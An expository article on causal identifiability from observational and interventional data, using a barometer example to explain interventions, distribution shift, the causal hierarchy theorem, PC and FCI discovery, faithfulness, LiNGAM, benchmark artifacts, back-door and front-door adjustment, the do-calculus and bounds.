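# Causal identifiability from observational and interventional data under distribution shift

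## Observation, intervention and distribution shift in a causal model

An ordinary statistical analysis estimates features of a distribution from samples of it, such as how often two events occur together or how well one predicts the other. These estimates work well as long as conditions stay the same. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that also deals with what would happen if somebody acted on the system that produced the data, or if its surroundings changed. The theory of identifiability is about whether a given kind of data, together with stated assumptions, uniquely determines the answer to a causal question.

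Causal inference needs more than probability theory because a distribution does not determine how it would differ under new external conditions (Pearl 2009, *Causal inference in statistics*). For instance, the joint frequencies of symptoms and diseases do not show whether curing a symptom would cure the disease. The analyst has to supply that information as causal assumptions, and needs a notation for them. The geneticist Sewall Wright began one in the 1920s, when he paired equations with diagrams of arrows. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare the three frameworks now in use (potential outcomes, structural equations and directed graphs) and find that they often lead to compatible results. Structural equations and graphs are more convenient for questions about changing conditions because they break a system into parts that can change one at a time.

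### Mechanisms and graphs

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each produced by a mechanism. In the formal definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, every variable Vᵢ gets its value from an assignment

vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes (its "parents") and uᵢ for unobserved noise, which has a probability distribution of its own. The arrow matters. An equation linking a disease to a symptom can run in either direction as algebra, but only one direction describes how the symptom comes about. A causal graph keeps track of this with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and it contains no cycles. As Pearl stresses, the strong claims in such a graph lie in the arrows it lacks. An arrow only allows for an influence, of whatever strength, while a missing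 arrow rules one out.

A barometer gives a simple example of a causal model. Air pressure is low with probability 0.3 and otherwise normal. The needle reads low with probability 0.9 if pressure is low and 0.1 if it is normal. A storm follows with probability 0.8 if pressure is low and 0.1 if it is normal. The graph has arrows from pressure to needle and from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm. We can write the needle's mechanism as a function of pressure and noise, where the noise is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The needle reads low if the noise is below 0.9 when pressure is low, or below 0.1 when pressure is normal.

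If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

For the barometer this means

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

The split can fail when two recorded variables share an unrecorded common cause (a hidden confounder). Bareinboim and colleagues use a game in which an observer records only the sum and difference of two dice. Neither number affects the other, but a sum of 2 means the difference must be 0, because the same dice produce both. If the observer misreports the sum as 2, the probability that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

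### Seeing the needle low and setting it low

Suppose that nobody touches the barometer. The probabilities of what one then sees make up the observational distribution. The needle reads low on 34% of days (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and on 22.3% of days it reads low and a storm follows (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1). Hence

P(storm | needle low) = 0.223 / 0.34 ≈ 0.66.

After a normal reading the figure is about 0.13, so the needle is a good forecaster.

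Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle to low. An intervention, in symbols do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In the equations, a constant takes the place of the function for X. In the factorisation, the factor for X drops out, which leaves the truncated factorisation:

P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all Vᵢ outside X

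for values v that agree with X = x, and zero for all others. Wang and colleagues trace the formula to work by Robins in 1986. It yields the interventional distribution, the probabilities of what one sees under the intervention. With the needle's factor gone, the barometer gives

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

which is just the share of all days that bring a storm. *Identifying Causal Effects*, a statistics lecture chapter, describes ordinary conditioning as selecting a sub-population and intervention as generating a new population. The days on which the needle falls by itself are a selected group, and pressure is low on 79% of them. The days on which a hand pushes it down are ordinary days, with low pressure on 30%.

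An observed association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to show a symptom, and physicians mostly give a drug to those who show it. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everybody were given the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody were. The drug harms patients without resistance, but it appears beneficial in the observational data because the treated group contains so many patients who were likely to survive anyway.

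All of this assumes that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, a property called autonomy or modularity. The assumption can be false, and few real interventions satisfy it as clearly as pushing a needle does. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how patients behave or report their outcomes, so that the outcome's mechanism depends on whether the treatment came about naturally or by intervention.

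### A rival model, and what identifiability means

A second model of the same barometer has only two variables, needle and storm. Nothing in the model causes the needle's position, but that position causes the weather. The needle reads low with probability 0.34, and a storm follows a low reading with probability 0.223/0.34 and a normal reading with probability 0.087/0.66. This is physically absurd, but the model gives exactly the same joint distribution of needle and storm as the pressure model.

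| Probability of | Pressure causes both | Needle causes storm |
|---|---|---|
| needle low, storm | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| needle low, no storm | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| needle normal, storm | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| needle normal, no storm | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| storm, if someone sets the needle low | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| storm, if someone sets the needle to normal | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Someone who records only the needle and the storms will find the same frequencies whichever model is true. People reject the model in which the needle causes storms because they know something about weather that isn't in the record. For two genes or two prices, there may be no such outside knowledge.

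A quantity is identifiable if all models that fit the stated assumptions and data agree on its value. Pearl's version for passive data runs as follows. Let A be a set of assumptions and Q(M) the value that a model M gives to the quantity of interest. Then Q is identifiable if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

where P(M) is the distribution of the recorded variables. The pressure model and the needle model have equal P and unequal Q. Unless some assumption excludes one of them, records of needle and storm therefore do not identify P(storm | do(needle low)). Nor is the barometer a freak case, since by the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues observation alone almost always leaves some questions about interventions open.

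The definition makes identifiability relative to A, so in the barometer example the same log can give different answers under different assumptions. If we assume that the needle has no effect on storms, the answer is the overall storm rate, 0.31. If we instead assume that the needle comes before the storm and that no hidden confounder links them, the answer is 0.66. Each assumption makes the answer identifiable, but the two contradict each other. If the keeper also records pressure, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that pressure is the only common cause. Adjusting for pressure then recovers the effect even if the needle might influence storms.

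A longer log would not tell the keeper what pushing the needle would do. A log of 100 days contains about 34 low readings, and its estimate of P(storm | needle low) has a standard error of about 0.08. With 10,000 days the standard error falls to about 0.008, but this only makes the estimate of the observational probability, 0.66, more precise. According to Pearl, the influence of a Bayesian statistician's priors tends to fade as data accumulate, while sensitivity to causal assumptions remains substantial at any sample size.

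Conversely, an identifiable quantity can't always be estimated in practice. In *Models, identifiability, and estimability in causal inference*, Maclaren counts the assumption that it can among the field's common and misguided ones. For example, the keeper who adjusts for pressure needs data from days on which the needle read low under normal pressure. A well-made barometer might produce one such day in 10,000, so collecting thirty of them would take about eight centuries, even though the effect is identifiable.

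### Shifts as changed mechanisms

An environment is a setting with its own distribution, in which people collect data or use a system. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a conclusion is based on and the one it is applied to. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) treats any real-world distribution as a product of causal mechanisms. On this view, a change in the distribution always comes from a change in at least one mechanism.

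If the needle jams at low, the new distribution is the one that do(needle low) produces, even though nobody chose to intervene. The needle reads low every day and storms follow on 31% of days, but a forecaster who relies on the old log still expects 66%. That forecaster is using what machine learning researchers call a shortcut, a predictor based on a correlation that holds in training but may not hold elsewhere. Most shifts are milder than a jam. If the instrument wears out until it reads low with probability 0.6 under low pressure and 0.4 under normal pressure, a low reading still carries some information, and P(storm | needle low) falls to 0.37. This wear is a soft intervention, which changes the mechanism that produces a variable without fixing the variable's value.

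A change of season alters a different mechanism. If low pressure becomes twice as common, with probability 0.6, while the barometer and the physics of storms stay the same, only one factor in the causal factorisation changes. If the same joint distribution is instead factorised as P(storm) × P(needle | storm) × P(pressure | needle, storm), all three factors change. The storm rate rises from 0.31 to 0.52, the chance of a low needle given a storm from 0.72 to 0.84, and the chance of low pressure given both from 0.97 to 0.99. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* bases its sparse mechanism shift hypothesis on this contrast. The hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors, whereas they affect many or all of the terms in a factorisation that ignores causal order.

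The hypothesis of independent mechanisms is plausible for a barometer, whose parts have little to do with one another, but doubtful for a system that includes people or other agents, since an agent that learns of a change elsewhere may change its own behavior in response. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) remarks that assuming independent mechanisms means assuming that the process contains no agents.

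Even in simple systems, some shifts fit the description badly. Richens and Everitt give selection of cases and a change in the set of variables as examples. If the keeper records only days with a low needle, a storm or both, the weather and the instrument stay the same, but every normal reading in the log comes with a storm, so a low needle seems to make storms less likely. On normal-pressure days in the log, the needle reads low 53% of the time and storms follow 53% of the time, but the two coincide on only 5% of those days. If pressure were their only link, they would coincide on 28%. Changing the probabilities in the three original mechanisms cannot produce this pattern, because the pattern violates the factorisation. Richens and Everitt observe that a random mixture of interventions can produce any distribution over a fixed set of variables, so some mixture would match the log, but it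 would misdescribe what the keeper did.

More data do not help here either. According to *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013), larger samples tend to correct sampling bias but not selection bias, and the selected part of a population may have a different causal graph from the whole. The usual remedy is to add a variable indicating that a case entered the records and to condition on it. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) represents selection within an ordinary structural causal model, where a double-headed arrow, which usually marks a hidden confounder, can also stand for a dependence created by selection.

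Missing variables cause a related confusion. The change of season raises the share of low readings from 0.34 to 0.58 and P(storm | needle low) from 0.66 to 0.75. An analyst with no record of pressure would think that the mechanisms behind both the needle and the storms had changed, when neither had. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which are changes in a variable's own mechanism, from observed shifts, which also reflect hidden confounders and selection. A new environment can also introduce something the old model doesn't include, such as a magnet beside the barometer. An analyst can often model the magnet as a change in the needle's mechanism. But if the task becomes forecasting floods, the old model has no mechanism that produces them.

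### The graph, the effect of an action, and a forecast that travels

Researchers use these models for different purposes. Some want to learn the graph, such as whether an arrow runs from the needle to the storm or from something else into both. They may want the whole graph or only the direct causes of one variable, as *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) notes of methods that compare several environments.

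Others want to know the effect of an action, often measured as the average causal effect, which is the difference in the expected outcome between two settings of a variable. For the needle, this effect is zero in the pressure model and 0.52 in the needle model. One can learn it without learning the graph. A keeper who sets the needle by coin toss on a few hundred days, and sees storms about equally often either way, has good evidence that the needle has little or no effect on storms, even if the keeper knows nothing about air pressure. Knowing the graph also may not determine the size of an effect. For example, a graph with a possible arrow from needle to storm and a hidden confounder of the two is compatible with many effect sizes.

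A third target is a prediction that holds in a new environment, which sometimes requires no causal knowledge. At another harbour with the same climate and a working barometer, 0.66 is the right forecast after a low reading, even though the needle does not cause storms. If the needle might be worn or jammed, a forecaster does better to measure pressure directly. The storm probabilities given pressure, 0.8 and 0.1, remain correct under any change in the instrument or in how often pressure is low, and become wrong only if the way storms depend on pressure changes. The knowledge a forecaster needs therefore depends on which mechanisms might change. Richens and Everitt study a demanding form of this target, in which an agent has to make good decisions under a large set of shifts. They measure its success by regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

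## What passive observation reveals about causal structure

The observational distribution alone is never enough to answer every question about interventions. Combined with assumptions about where independences come from, or about the form of the mechanisms, it can determine part of the causal graph and sometimes all of it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues arrange causal questions in three layers. The first two, seeing and doing, correspond to observational and interventional distributions. The third is about what would have happened in the same case under other conditions, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it. A fully specified structural causal model determines the answers to questions in all three layers.

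Two models agree at a layer if they imply the same answer to every question in it. Let M* be the true model. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to M*, if every model that agrees with M* at the lower layer also agrees with it at the higher. If the layer of doing collapsed to the layer of seeing, the observational distribution would determine the effect of every intervention. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one of them. One exception is a model in which X is a coin toss and Y copies X, where experiments settle every question about what would have happened otherwise.

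Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions, even in special cases. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing a second model whenever variables in the true model depend on one another. In the second model, a single hidden noise variable sets all the recorded variables, and none of these affects another. For the barometer, this model is like a lottery that draws a complete day's entry (pressure, needle and storm) with the frequencies found in the log. Its log would look the same as the real one, but if the pressure were forced to low, the probability of a storm would be 0.8 in the original model and 0.31 in the lottery.

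If the recorded variables are all independent, the rival model must instead include an effect that doesn't show up in the observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery depend on two separate fair coins. In the rival model, patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover if the first coin shows heads, or if they get the treatment while the first coin shows tails and the second heads. Without intervention, nobody with that second combination gets the treatment, because the coins don't match. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, as in the original model, but treating everybody would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

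Experiments have a similar limit. If half the patients in each arm of a trial survive, the drug could do nothing, or it could save half of all patients and kill the other half.

The theorem applies to an analyst who has only data from a lower layer and knows nothing else about the model, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Some of the best-known results in the field give conditions under which such data, together with modest assumptions, support causal conclusions.

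### Chains, forks and colliders

An association between two variables can disappear among cases that share the value of a third. In the barometer's log, needle and storm are associated, but among low-pressure days alone the needle carries no information about storms, and the same is true among normal-pressure days. The true graph, needle ← pressure → storm, is a fork, and it implies this conditional independence. So do the chain needle → pressure → storm and its reverse. With p for pressure, n for needle and s for storm, Bayes' rule turns the factorisation of each graph into those of the other two:

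P(p) P(n | p) P(s | p) = P(n) P(p | n) P(s | p) = P(s) P(p | s) P(n | p)

The three graphs can produce the same observational distributions, but their interventional distributions differ. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, where each variable is 0 or 1 and each arrow copies its input with occasional errors. If the error rate is 10% at both arrows, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain, but leaves that probability at 0.5 in the reverse chain.

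In a collider, X → Y ← Z, by contrast, the two causes are independent until one conditions on their common effect. Suppose that on 20% of days, whatever the weather, somebody leaves a magnet beside the barometer that holds the needle at low. The magnet's presence is independent of the pressure. But on days with a low needle, pressure is low 79% of the time if there is no magnet and only 30% of the time if there is one.

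*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) states the general rule, known as d-separation. A set of variables S blocks a path if S includes a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and S includes neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If S blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given S.

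A Markov equivalence class consists of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Verma and Pearl (1990). Two graphs are in the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and share every collider whose two causes are not linked by an arrow. The two chains and the fork are therefore in the same class, while X → Y ← Z is the only graph in its class. If an arrow connects every pair of the three variables, the graph implies no independence, so all six such graphs are in one class.

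### PC and FCI

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, recovers the equivalence class from data. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every independence in the data reflects the graph. Its steps are easy to follow on a log of four variables: magnet, pressure, needle and storm.

1. Draw a line without direction between every pair of variables, six lines in all.
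2. Test each connected pair for independence, first unconditionally, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. When a pair turns out independent, delete its line and note which variables separated it. The lines magnet–pressure and magnet–storm go in the first round, and needle–storm goes once the test conditions on pressure. This leaves magnet–needle–pressure–storm.
3. Look at every path A–B–C whose ends have no line between them. If B was not among the variables that separated A and C, make B a collider. Magnet and pressure were independent without any help from the needle, so both get an arrow into it. Pressure did separate needle and storm, so pressure is not a collider.
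4. Direct any remaining line for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Repeat until nothing changes.

In this log the last step changes nothing. The keeper has learned, without touching the instrument, that pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. The line between pressure and storm stays undirected because both directions imply the same independences. The last step would matter if the log also recorded a flag that the keeper raises when the needle reads low. The line between needle and flag would then have to point towards the flag, since an arrow from flag to needle would make the needle a collider between the flag and the magnet.

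Now suppose the keeper does not record pressure. Magnet and storm are independent, both are associated with the needle, and they become dependent when we condition on the needle. PC returns magnet → needle ← storm, which wrongly implies that storms move the needle. The error comes from PC's assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops this assumption. It begins by deleting lines much as PC does, then runs additional tests, because when some variables are hidden, the recorded variables that separate a pair need not be neighbours of either. On the line between A and B in its output, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A, a tail at B means that it does, and a circle at B means that B may or may not cause A. Arrowheads at both ends mean that neither causes the other and that a hidden confounder links them.

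When the log omits pressure, FCI puts arrowheads at the needle and circles at the magnet and the storm. These marks rule out the needle causing storms, but leave open whether storms move the needle or something unrecorded drives both. The magnet data let us reject the rival model in which the needle causes storms. That model predicts storms on 66% of magnet days, but they occurred on 31%, the same as on other days.

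### When effects cancel

Both algorithms rely on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none from cancelling effects. Consider three variables with independent noise terms of variance 1:

X = U₁

Y = 2X + U₂

Z = 3Y − 6X + U₃

Each unit of X raises Z by 6 through Y and lowers it by 6 directly. Substituting for Y gives Z = 3U₂ + U₃, so X and Z are independent even though X is a direct cause of Z. PC therefore deletes the edge between them in its first round of tests. Because it separated them without conditioning on Y, it makes Y a collider and returns X → Y ← Z, which omits the true arrow X → Z and reverses Y → Z. The mistake cannot be detected from these data because the wrong graph fits them perfectly. It would become detectable after a shift that weakened the effect of X on Y from 2 to 1. Each extra unit of X would then lower Z by 3,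 while the graph from PC implies no effect.

An analyst who knows the order in which the variables arise does not have this problem. Uhler and colleagues note that such an analyst only needs to test each possible arrow separately. Here that means testing whether X and Z are dependent given Y, and this dependence is strong.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires the coefficients to satisfy an equation, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy it with probability zero. This defence is weak for systems built to cancel disturbances. A good thermostat, for example, makes indoor temperature almost independent of the weather, even though the weather constantly affects it.

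In finite samples, a near-cancellation can mislead PC as much as an exact one. If the direct effect in the example is −5.9 instead of −6, the correlation between X and Z is about 0.03. With 1,000 observations the standard error is also about 0.03, so a test will usually miss the dependence and PC will return the same wrong graph. With enough data, PC finds the correct equivalence class for any given faithful distribution, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

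Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a stronger assumption in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). For linear models with Gaussian noise, it requires that every partial correlation exceed some threshold λ unless the graph forces it to be zero. The threshold that PC needs shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so λ = 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 observations.

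Uhler and colleagues calculated how often linear models violate this condition when their coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1. They simulated 10,000 random graphs per setting. With ten variables, each connected to two others on average, about 90% of models had at least one correlation below 0.01 that should have counted as a dependence. At a threshold of 0.001 the share was still about 70%, and at 0.1 it was close to 100%. They also proved lower bounds. For a tree with p variables, the share of violations is at least

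1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

which is about 9% for ten variables and λ = 0.01. If the ten variables form a single loop (ignoring the direction of the arrows), the bound rises to 37%, because two routes between the same variables can offset each other.

A single weak correlation, for any pair of variables and any conditioning set, counts as a violation, so PC may still recover much of the graph in these cases. The result also depends on the uniform coefficients. Excluding coefficients near zero removed many violations in trees but made little difference in dense graphs, where effects can cancel along many paths.

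Nonlinear models have the same problem. Olko and colleagues found that even in sparse graphs of six variables, only about half of their simulated distributions met a threshold of 0.03. They then tested how much this affects methods that model the mechanisms with neural networks. On 90 simulated five-variable datasets, they trained the same kind of networks that had generated the data and scored every possible graph, which ruled out poor search and unsuitable models as causes of failure. The procedure identified the right structure in 34 of the 90 datasets when given 2,500 observations, and in 35 when given 8,000. The datasets that needed the most observations were those closest to violating faithfulness.

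### Restricting the form of the mechanisms

Independence tests cannot determine the causal direction between two variables considered alone. If the mechanism is linear and the noise Gaussian, even the full joint distribution cannot determine it. For example, let B = 2A + N, where A and N are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Then B has variance 5, and the model A = 0.4B + N′, with independent Gaussian noise N′ of variance 0.2, generates exactly the same distribution. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for this reversal in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*. They also prove that the posterior probability of the true direction does not approach 1 as observations accumulate. Its limit depends on the priors and is one half under a standard choice.

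The tie between the two directions depends on the noise being Gaussian. In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) showed that the complete causal structure is identifiable when the mechanisms are linear, there are no hidden confounders, and the noise terms are non-Gaussian. This model is called LiNGAM.

For example, let A be uniform between −1 and 1, and let B = A + N, where N is independent of A and also uniform between −1 and 1. A regression of B on A leaves N as the residual, which is independent of A, as the noise in a causal model should be. A regression of A on B has slope 0.5 and leaves the residual A − 0.5B, which equals 0.5(A − N). This residual is uncorrelated with B but not independent of it. When B is close to 2, both A and N must be close to 1, so the residual is close to 0. When B is 0, the residual can lie anywhere between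 −1 and 1. No linear model with independent noise therefore runs from B to A, so under the assumptions A must cause B. If A and N were Gaussian with equal variances, their sum and difference would be independent, and the test could not determine the direction.

*Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing et al., 2008) extended the approach to models of the form B = f(A) + N. If f is nonlinear, usually only one direction fits, even with Gaussian noise. For example, suppose A is standard Gaussian and B = A² + N. The best prediction of A from B is always 0, because for any B, A is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the residual is A itself. Large values of B mostly come from values of A far from zero, so the spread of the residual depends on B and the reverse model fails.

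These methods replace one kind of assumption with another. If noise multiplies the effect instead of adding to it, or if a hidden confounder drives both variables, the residuals may depend on the supposed cause in both directions, and the analyst can tell that the model is wrong. It is worse if only the false direction happens to pass the test, because the analyst would then accept it.

### Benchmarks and the scale of variables

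Researchers mostly evaluate these methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, argued that an algorithm can find much of the causal order in many such benchmarks by sorting the variables by variance. Typical simulations unintentionally allow this because each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

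The linear Gaussian pair above shows how this happens. Some algorithms choose the graph with the smallest total squared error. For A → B, that total is the variance of A plus the variance left in B once A is known, 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A, it is 5 + 0.2 = 5.2. The algorithm therefore picks the true direction, although the distribution is equally compatible with both. Recording A in a unit one-tenth the size multiplies its values by ten. The totals become 101 for A → B and 25 for B → A, so the algorithm picks B → A instead.

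Reisach and colleagues measured how closely variance follows causal order by calculating the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. The share averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. They then wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimisation. After the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

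The objection does not apply to every method. PC is insensitive to scale when its independence tests ignore units. The original LiNGAM procedure was sensitive to scale, but in *DirectLiNGAM*, Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011) developed another way to estimate the model, which Reisach and colleagues describe as scale-invariant.

Scale may sometimes be legitimate evidence. A linear Gaussian model is identifiable if all its noise terms have the same variance, or if the analyst knows the variances. Equal noise variance is a strong assumption for real measurements, and a shared unit does not guarantee it. Reisach and colleagues mention a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

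Rescaling the simulated data does not remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, and the first also has variance 1, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise along the arrows whatever the units, so a method can use them to guess the direction of the chain. PC cannot orient such a chain, so it would look worse than a method that exploits this artifact of the simulation.

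Olko and colleagues tuned four neural methods with the same procedure and compared them on the same simulated datasets. On graphs with ten variables, the average F1 score was between 0.52 and 0.61. F1 combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, and a perfect score is 1. Real data are harder to use as a test because the true graph is usually unknown, or known only in part from experts who may be wrong. Reisach and colleagues examined a well-known set of protein measurements that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They found that sorting the variables by variance recovered their causal order little better than chance, with a score of 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5. None of the algorithms they compared consistently outperformed the others on those data, whether raw or rescaled.

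## Predicting actions and new environments from a known causal graph

An analyst may know the causal graph, from background knowledge or from methods like those above, but not the functions or the noise. If the data cover every variable in the graph and every combination of their values, the truncated factorisation gives the effect of any action. If some variables are hidden, some of its factors are missing, and the graph determines whether the analyst can compute the effect without them.

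### Adjusting for common causes

A back-door path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X. Association along such a path is not an effect of X. A set of variables Z satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion if it blocks all back-door paths and contains no descendant of X. In that case

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Take the barometer's graph and allow for a possible arrow from needle to storm. The only back-door path is needle ← pressure → storm, and pressure blocks it. A keeper who has recorded pressure can therefore calculate

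P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31.

Ordinary conditioning gives 0.66 because it weights the same two storm rates by the pressure frequencies on days with a low needle.

The ban on descendants prevents the analyst from adjusting away part of the effect. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure will make it look ineffective. But the ban is stricter than necessary. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) cites an exact criterion by Shpitser, which excludes only the variables on a directed path from X to Y and their descendants.

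Statisticians who work with potential outcomes derive the same formula from different premises. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) list them in *Causal Foundation Models*: among cases with the same covariates, treatment is independent of how each case would respond; every treatment occurs at every covariate value; and one case's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and each treatment has only one version. They regard the first premise, called ignorability, as untestable in practice. In the barometer example, it amounts to assuming that pressure is the only common cause, which we cannot confirm from the log.

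### Using an intermediate step

Sometimes nobody has recorded the common cause, but the data include the step through which X acts on Y. Suppose the keeper decides whether to raise a flag from the needle alone, raising it on 90% of days when the needle is low and on 10% of other days. Fishing crews tend to stay in port when they see the flag, and also when they notice signs of low pressure. The log records the needle, the flag and whether the boats stayed in port, but not the pressure.

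| | Boats stay in port, needle low | Boats stay in port, needle normal |
|---|---|---|
| flag up | 82% | 52% |
| flag down | 52% | 22% |

Boats stay in port on 79% of days with a low needle and on 25% of other days. Much of this difference comes from the weather. To remove the weather's contribution, the keeper can first calculate the flag's effect on the boats. The needle blocks the back-door path from flag to boats, so adjusting for it gives a probability of staying in port of 0.34 × 0.82 + 0.66 × 0.52 ≈ 0.62 with the flag up and 0.32 with it down. The needle and the flag have no common cause, so the needle's effect on the flag needs no adjustment. Combining the two steps gives a probability of staying in port of 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.59 if somebody sets the needle low and 0.35 if they set it to normal. The needle's effect is 0.24, less than half the observed difference of 0.54.

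In general, this front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all values of X. Pearl's criterion requires that Z lie on every directed path from X to Y, that no back-door path from X to Z be open, and that X block every back-door path from Z to Y. The example would violate it if the keeper glanced at the sky before raising the flag, or if the crews could see the needle themselves. Wu and Robeva prove that only the requirement about directed paths is indispensable. If some route from X to Y bypasses Z, there are distributions for which the formula gives the wrong answer, whereas in some graphs it remains correct when either or both of the other requirements fail.

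### The do-calculus

Both formulas follow from three rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule lets us rewrite an expression if a certain separation holds in an edited copy of the graph. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and "separate" means d-separate, as defined above.

1. Adding or dropping an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
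2. Exchanging an action for an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Adding or dropping an action. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. (Arrows into a member of Z stay if, once the arrows into X are gone, that member is an ancestor of something in W.)

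The second rule is the back-door idea in general form. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only back-door paths, and if these are blocked, seeing Z is as good as setting it. For the barometer, with n for needle, s for storm and p for pressure, the derivation takes three lines:

P(s | do(n)) = Σ_p P(s | do(n), p) P(p | do(n)), by ordinary probability

= Σ_p P(s | n, p) P(p | do(n)), by rule 2

= Σ_p P(s | n, p) P(p), by rule 3.

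If the graph has no arrow from needle to storm, rule 3 alone gives P(s | do(n)) = P(s), so the keeper doesn't need a record of pressure.

To identify an effect, the analyst applies the rules until no *do* remains. An analyst who finds no such derivation might simply have missed it. Shpitser and Pearl removed this doubt in 2006 with an algorithm, usually called ID, that either returns a formula or reports failure. It splits the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden confounders and tries to recover each group's contribution from the data. When it reports failure, there are two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution in which the effect differs. The rules are therefore complete for this problem, meaning that they yield a formula for every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives another proof, which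 also dates from 2006.

The rules are complete only relative to the assumptions that the graph expresses. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) note in *External Validity* that an effect the rules cannot derive may still be estimable if the analyst also assumes, for example, linear mechanisms. Completeness also depends on the kind of data. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, study analysts who have an arbitrary collection of partial distributions instead of one joint distribution. They construct a graph with four recorded variables, X, W, Z and T, and assume the analyst knows only the joint distributions of X and Z, of X and T, and of Z and W. These determine the joint distribution of W and T, but no sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps derives it. They allow only step-by-step rewriting of the terms already in an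 expression, so the result does not rule out a formula found by other means.

### Bounds when identification fails

If pressure is unrecorded and the needle might affect storms, no formula exists. The pressure model and the needle model both fit this graph and the log, and they give 0.31 and 0.66. But the log still excludes some answers. On 34% of days the needle reads low by itself, so setting it low would change nothing, and storms follow on 22.3% of all days in this way. On the other 66% the keeper doesn't know what a low needle would have done. It might have been followed by a storm on none of those days or on all of them. Therefore

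0.223 ≤ P(storm | do(needle low)) ≤ 0.223 + 0.66 = 0.883.

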